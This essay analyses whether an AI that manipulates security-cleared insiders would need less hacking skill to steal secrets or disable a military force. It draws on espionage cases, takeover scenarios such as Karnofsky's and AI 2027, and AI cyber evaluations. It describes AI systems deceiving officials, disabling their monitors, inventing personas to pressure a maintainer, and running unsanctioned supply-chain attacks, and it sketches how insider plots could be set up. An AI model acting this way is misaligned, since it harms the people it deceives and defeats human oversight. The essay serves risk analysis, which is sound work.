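A person can also refuse, as the software maintainer did when Mythos 5 pressed for approval of its code. According to records released in a lawsuit, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Commanders have good reason to want software that doesn't refuse lawful orders. But a model that rarely refuses would also be more likely to help an insider who is misusing their own login, where a human assistant might have asked questions or told security.

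Two-person control remains in place, but it protects less if both people ask the same model whether an action is sensible. A wrong answer could mislead them both, just as a false message from headquarters could. Authentication codes don't have this weakness, because a crew can check them without asking a model.

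## Would manipulating cleared people reduce the hacking that a takeover needs?

Manipulating cleared people would reduce the hacking needed to steal secrets, because a cooperative insider can replace hacking altogether. Disabling a military force is harder. One insider can get an attacker's code past an air gap, but the attacker still needs code that works on the equipment inside, or many more insiders.

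The general argument has five steps:

1. Cleared people routinely cross the boundaries that protect classified systems.
2. A stranger can recruit or deceive some of them remotely.
3. An AI could do this at least as well as a human intelligence service and with far more people, without anyone stopping it.
4. What those people can carry or do is what a takeover requires.
5. An AI that can manipulate them therefore needs less hacking capability.

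### Which boundaries people cross

Plenty of evidence supports the first step. Administrators carry updates in, and analysts move files between networks. Manning carried discs out for months, and agent.btz probably got in because someone used a thumb drive carelessly.

But these boundaries protect information, and someone who can read a war plan on JWICS usually can't order anyone to carry it out. Crews also check nuclear orders against codes that ordinary JWICS users don't have. So the first step of the argument is sound for reading and copying information, but much weaker for giving orders.

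### Whether a stranger could reach the right people

David Slater's case is the best evidence for the second step. Someone he knew only through messages got Secret information from him, and hardly disguised what they wanted. The argument requires only that some people will cooperate, so even one good case gives it substantial support.

It is harder to show that the people who cooperate will be the ones an attacker needs. Slater and the others in the public cases gave away only information, and an attacker who needs a particular permission may have only a few dozen people to approach.

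### Whether an AI could outdo an intelligence service

The third step combines claims about skill, scale and secrecy. Experiments give good support to the claim about skill. An AI changed more minds than champion debaters did, and won more trust over a week than trained human partners did. But recruiting also takes work outside the conversation. The Dutch service that reportedly got a technician into Natanz set up companies to give him a reason to be there. An AI would have to hire people for that kind of work or deceive them into doing it.

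Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument about scale in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training the first AI with human-level skills would take about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy would take about 10^14 per second. The same amount of computing could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the developer could use its training computers to run about 300 million copies for a year.

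That would be more than a dozen copies for each of the 21.5 million people whose vetting files hackers stole from the US government. Karnofsky's inputs are rough, and he chose them to represent human-level AI arriving fairly early, around 2036. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether so many new workers would be useful outside certain fields. Its author still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and doesn't think it depends on such large numbers. Recruiting cleared people wouldn't require that many copies either, because a few thousand could keep up a great many slow conversations.

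The claim that nobody would stop the AI is the weakest of the three. Some targets will report an approach, and if investigators link the reports quickly, they may stop the campaign before it recruits anyone.

Targets could also have their own AI systems. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes giving people a locally run AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read. He points to a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He accepts that getting everyone to use such tools would take too long, and suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions. Cleared people would be a natural group to add, because their employers already tell them what they may carry and whom they must report.

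Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems with goals of their own win the trust of governments and kill almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) objected in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in that ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the discussion beneath his post, Abram Demski argued that the defensive tools would come from AI systems allied against humanity, which could supply poor versions of any tool that threatened their plan. Tom Davidson thought this would be risky for them, because human experts might notice good ideas that the AI had left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build the defences in time, and asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by other AI systems.

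The disagreement is mostly about whether the defenders will have a trustworthy AI. Message checkers could help a lot if a single system is acting against its developer's wishes while its rivals still work as intended, but they would help little if every leading system shared the attacker's aims.

### What one insider can supply

The fourth step is the most doubtful. An operation against a classified system consists of several tasks, and an insider who can do one of them may be unable to help with the next. The table shows how much one ordinary insider, such as an analyst or a technician, could contribute to each task in two operations. The ratings are judgements based on the cases described earlier.

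| Task | What it involves | Stealing documents | Disabling a military force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Learning which systems matter and how they work | Fully: the insider knows the files or can search for them | Partly: they know their own unit's equipment |
| Entry | Getting past the locked door and the air gap | Fully | Partly: one site or network out of several |
| Privileges | Having permission to open, run or change things | Fully, for whatever their account opens | Partly: the most dangerous acts need a second person |
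| Payload | Having code that produces the intended effect | Not needed | Not at all |
| Delivery | Getting the code onto the target and running | Not needed | Partly: on machines they can reach |
| Feedback | Finding out what happened and adjusting | Fully: they can answer questions and go back for more | Partly: slowly, and only about their own site |
| Persistence | Keeping access for as long as necessary | Fully, until somebody catches them | Partly: they might restore the code after a clean-up |
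| Final effect | Achieving what the attacker wanted | Fully: the secrets are outside | Not at all: other units can still act |

### Stealing documents

Without an insider's help, someone stealing documents from an isolated network needs malware that can cross an air gap in both directions. Nathan Laatsch got classified material out by copying it onto a notepad. His FBI contact, who collected the drive in a park, needed a believable identity but no hacking skill.

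Hacking still has advantages. Laatsch delivered about thirty documents, while a program can copy everything that matches a pattern. The recipient also depends on the insider's judgement about what to take.

Stolen documents could also make a later attack easier. An attacker who learned which software a system runs could build a copy outside and practise on it, which would remove much of the guesswork normally involved in attacking an air-gapped system.

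A few insiders could even supply the hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the CIA, took material on the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing it in 2017. But people who write such tools are a small part of the cleared workforce, and a tool for breaking into ordinary phones and computers won't necessarily work on a military radio. Publication also lets manufacturers fix the flaws that the tools exploit.

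### Disabling a military force

Suppose an AI needs to stop a country's armed forces, for a week, from destroying the data centres it runs on. It could try to rely mostly on insiders or mostly on hacking.

In the first plan, each insider switches off or damages something they can reach. This takes little technical skill, but the force has many units, which all have to fail at about the same time. Suppose the AI needs 20 insiders, each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping their part secret until the chosen day, and one exposure ruins the plan. The chance that all 20 stay hidden is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. With five insiders, it would be about 59 per cent.

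The AI would also have to find these people. At the illustrative rates used earlier, where one approach in a thousand succeeds and one in twenty is reported, recruiting 20 insiders would take about 20,000 approaches and produce about 1,000 reports. The AI would also need one of its recruits in each of the right places.

In the second plan, one or two insiders carry in code that spreads across a network that many units share, so far fewer people have to keep the secret. But the code has to work the first time, on equipment its author can't see. It also has to do something worse than infect computers, since American forces went on fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan while the military was clearing agent.btz from its networks.

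So an attacker can, to some extent, use insiders in place of hacking skill. But investigators are most likely to discover the plan that requires the least hacking.

An insider who handles entry and delivery saves the attacker a lot of effort, because effort adds up across tasks. But the attacker still needs enough skill for the hardest remaining task. Suppose that, on a scale of ten, entry takes a skill of 6, delivery 5 and the payload 9. The attacker needs a skill of 9 with or without the insider's help.

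An air gap complicates this, because even the best hacker may have no way into a system with no outside connection. An insider then makes the operation possible for an attacker with a skill of 9, but doesn't help one with a skill of 6, who still couldn't build the payload. Crude damage would need a simpler payload, which might take a skill of only 4, but it probably wouldn't keep a whole force out of action for a week.

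### How writers on takeover expect it to happen

The takeover Karnofsky describes relies on human helpers, but most of them don't need clearances. In his account, AI systems recruit people by deceiving them, threatening them or promising to treat them well after the takeover. The recruits rent servers and buy property, and the AI systems can run there safely because the official owners are human. He also suggests that threats might get political leaders or the heads of AI companies to cooperate.

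Hacking appears at several points in Karnofsky's account. If people have built only a few human-level systems, one of them first has to break into enough servers to copy itself. If companies are running huge numbers of them, the systems might exploit security holes in the companies' servers to fake what they are doing. Later, they might look for ways to take control of human weapons. They could win by taking over most of the world's computers, building a larger army, or developing a weapon such as an engineered disease. A cleared technician on a military base might help with the weapons but not with the company servers, which aren't on a classified network. An employee of the company that runs the servers could help the systems exploit them.

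Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors describe a takeover that involves almost no spying on the AI's behalf. Agent-5, the most advanced American system in their scenario, becomes an adviser to senior officials, and some copies run on especially secure computers for classified work. It persuades commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they put it in charge of more of the military. A Chinese system makes the same argument in Beijing, and the two systems then strike a secret bargain. The AI eventually kills people with biological weapons and drones, and it doesn't have to seize a military network from outside.

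In a separate note on persuasion, AI 2027 stops short of claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk an ordinary person into betraying their country. It says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The plot mainly depends on officials continuing to accept Agent-5's advice, which has been good so far.

*AI 2027* therefore offers the best support for the fourth step of the argument, because a general can openly and legally give an AI control of weapons, while a clerk with a thumb drive can't. But the scenario is weak evidence about hacking. Its AI systems are also superhuman hackers and have secretly disabled the programs that monitor them, so it doesn't show whether a persuasive AI with poor technical skills would have succeeded. It also depends on officials having invited the AI in, which an outsider writing to cleared staff couldn't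 count on.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction by nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he lists four things an AI would need:

- an aim that includes extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
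- the ability to keep going without people to support it

His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. On this view, an AI would have to persuade people and also control machines. The two requirements overlap more than the list suggests, because an AI could gain some control of a chemical plant by persuading the people who run it.

Vermeer's team counted a plan as successful only if nobody survived, which is a stricter test than a takeover has to meet. They judged that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. An AI could take power without killing everyone, and might need people alive to keep things running. The team considered two threats more capable of causing extinction, engineered diseases and powerful greenhouse gases, and neither obviously requires access to a classified network.

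TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* is closer to the argument examined here. It describes a scenario in which an AI takes over by combining social engineering with long-term planning, and claims that this becomes possible once AI systems have certain dangerous capabilities. It presents the scenario as one of many possible routes, not a prediction. It cites Anthropic's 2025 report on a spying campaign in which AI did much of the hacking. That campaign is good evidence that AI can hack, but it doesn't show that manipulation can replace hacking.

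Buterin is the most sceptical of these writers about an easy AI victory. He thinks hacking, persuasion and disease are each "far from a slam-dunk", and that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an already powerful AI from attacking. Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, but he still expected humanity to lose if the first superintelligent AI was deceptive and both its developer and the US government trusted it.

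None of these writers gives an important role to a cleared person who copies secrets onto a thumb drive. They worry most about people with money, servers or authority. A takeover could still involve classified systems, because secrets would help an AI learn what a government suspects and how its forces would respond. But an insider can carry those secrets out without a hacker.

### Hacking that helps manipulation

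Hacking can also make manipulation easier, which complicates the argument that manipulation is a way to avoid hacking. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had broken into its Office of Personnel Management and taken the vetting files of 21.5 million people. The head of the office told Congress that the intruders had used a contractor's stolen login.

People applying for a clearance fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, past drug use and, in some cases, mental health treatment. The government asks these questions to find out who might be open to pressure, and a recruiter could use the answers for the same purpose. The form also lists old colleagues and neighbours, whose names an impostor could use. American officials suspected China of stealing the files, but prosecutors haven't publicly linked them to any of the recruitment cases described earlier.

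The files were on an unclassified system, where ordinary hacking could reach them. An AI could break into systems like this and use what it found to choose and deceive people who work on air-gapped systems. It would still need hacking skill, but its target would be easier. Many of the people in the files have since retired or paid off their debts, though their relatives abroad are mostly the same.

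Dickson Yeo obtained some of the same information without hacking, by advertising a job. Hacking can make a campaign like his faster and larger.

Manipulation can help hacking in turn. After technical routes failed, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its code. An attacker with both skills can switch to one when they get stuck using the other.

### How good AI has become at hacking

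The less hacking skill an AI has, the more it would gain from manipulating cleared people, but the best models' hacking skills have grown quickly. AISI tests these models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking problems. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

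Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both then did better than that trend predicted.

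Such skills soon spread beyond a few companies. AISI later found that two leading models that anyone can download were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and Astra was the company's first model to receive it. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserves it for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

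These results don't show that a model could attack an air-gapped system. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, which is what an air gap prevents. The model also sees the result of each step before choosing the next, whereas code carried across on a drive would have to handle all 32 steps by itself. The ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. OpenAI's rating covers attacks on well-defended systems, but those systems can still be connected to the internet.

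Another result is more relevant to isolated networks. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's safeguards against dangerous hacking switched off.

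If an attacker corrupted the right update, a cleared administrator could carry it across an air gap during normal work, without the attacker ever writing to them. Better hacking would then reduce the need for manipulation, the reverse of what the argument claims. AISI's simulations didn't test whether tampered code would pass the checks at a classified site or do anything useful once inside.

AI might also make the payload easier to build one day. Unlike ordinary malware, a capable model running on an isolated network could explore it and change its own plan, so an insider who brought one in would provide much of the feedback an attack needs as well as the entry. The strongest models need far more computing power than an office workstation has, and monitoring software would have a good chance of detecting one. But smaller models keep improving, and some classified networks now have servers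 built to run AI, so the lack of computing power may not remain an obstacle.

Buterin expects defenders to gain the advantage in hacking. He argues that once developers can use AI to find every flaw before they release their software, attackers will have little left to exploit. Part of his evidence is a trend in software errors from an AI-written survey, and he admits he is more optimistic than most experts. If he is right, people could become a more attractive target, because an AI that can't find a flaw in the code has more reason to look for someone with a password.

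### What "reduce" could mean

People who agree on all this evidence could still reach different conclusions, because "reduce the hacking that a takeover needs" has at least three meanings.

Manipulating cleared people could make the whole operation easier. It does make stealing documents easier, because the insider does nearly everything and the attacker only has to be convincing. It could also ease a takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, where officials hand over control because they trust the AI. Fairly ordinary manipulation would be enough in both cases, provided the right person is willing to listen.

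An AI that used 20 insiders to disable a force would need less hacking, but it would have to be much better at finding people, keeping them loyal and hiding the plan. Using insiders would suit an AI that is better with people than with computers, but the best models are now good at both. An AI that could do the hacking itself would have little reason to risk 1,000 reports to the authorities.

Finally, manipulation and hacking might be useful only together. Stuxnet's payload would have been useless if nobody had got it into the plant, and a person with access couldn't have damaged the centrifuges in that way without it. An insider doesn't lower the hacking skill required for such an attack, because a willing technician is no help to an AI that can't write the payload. An AI that can write it may need only the technician. For attacks of this kind, AIs therefore gain more from manipulating cleared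 people as their hacking improves.
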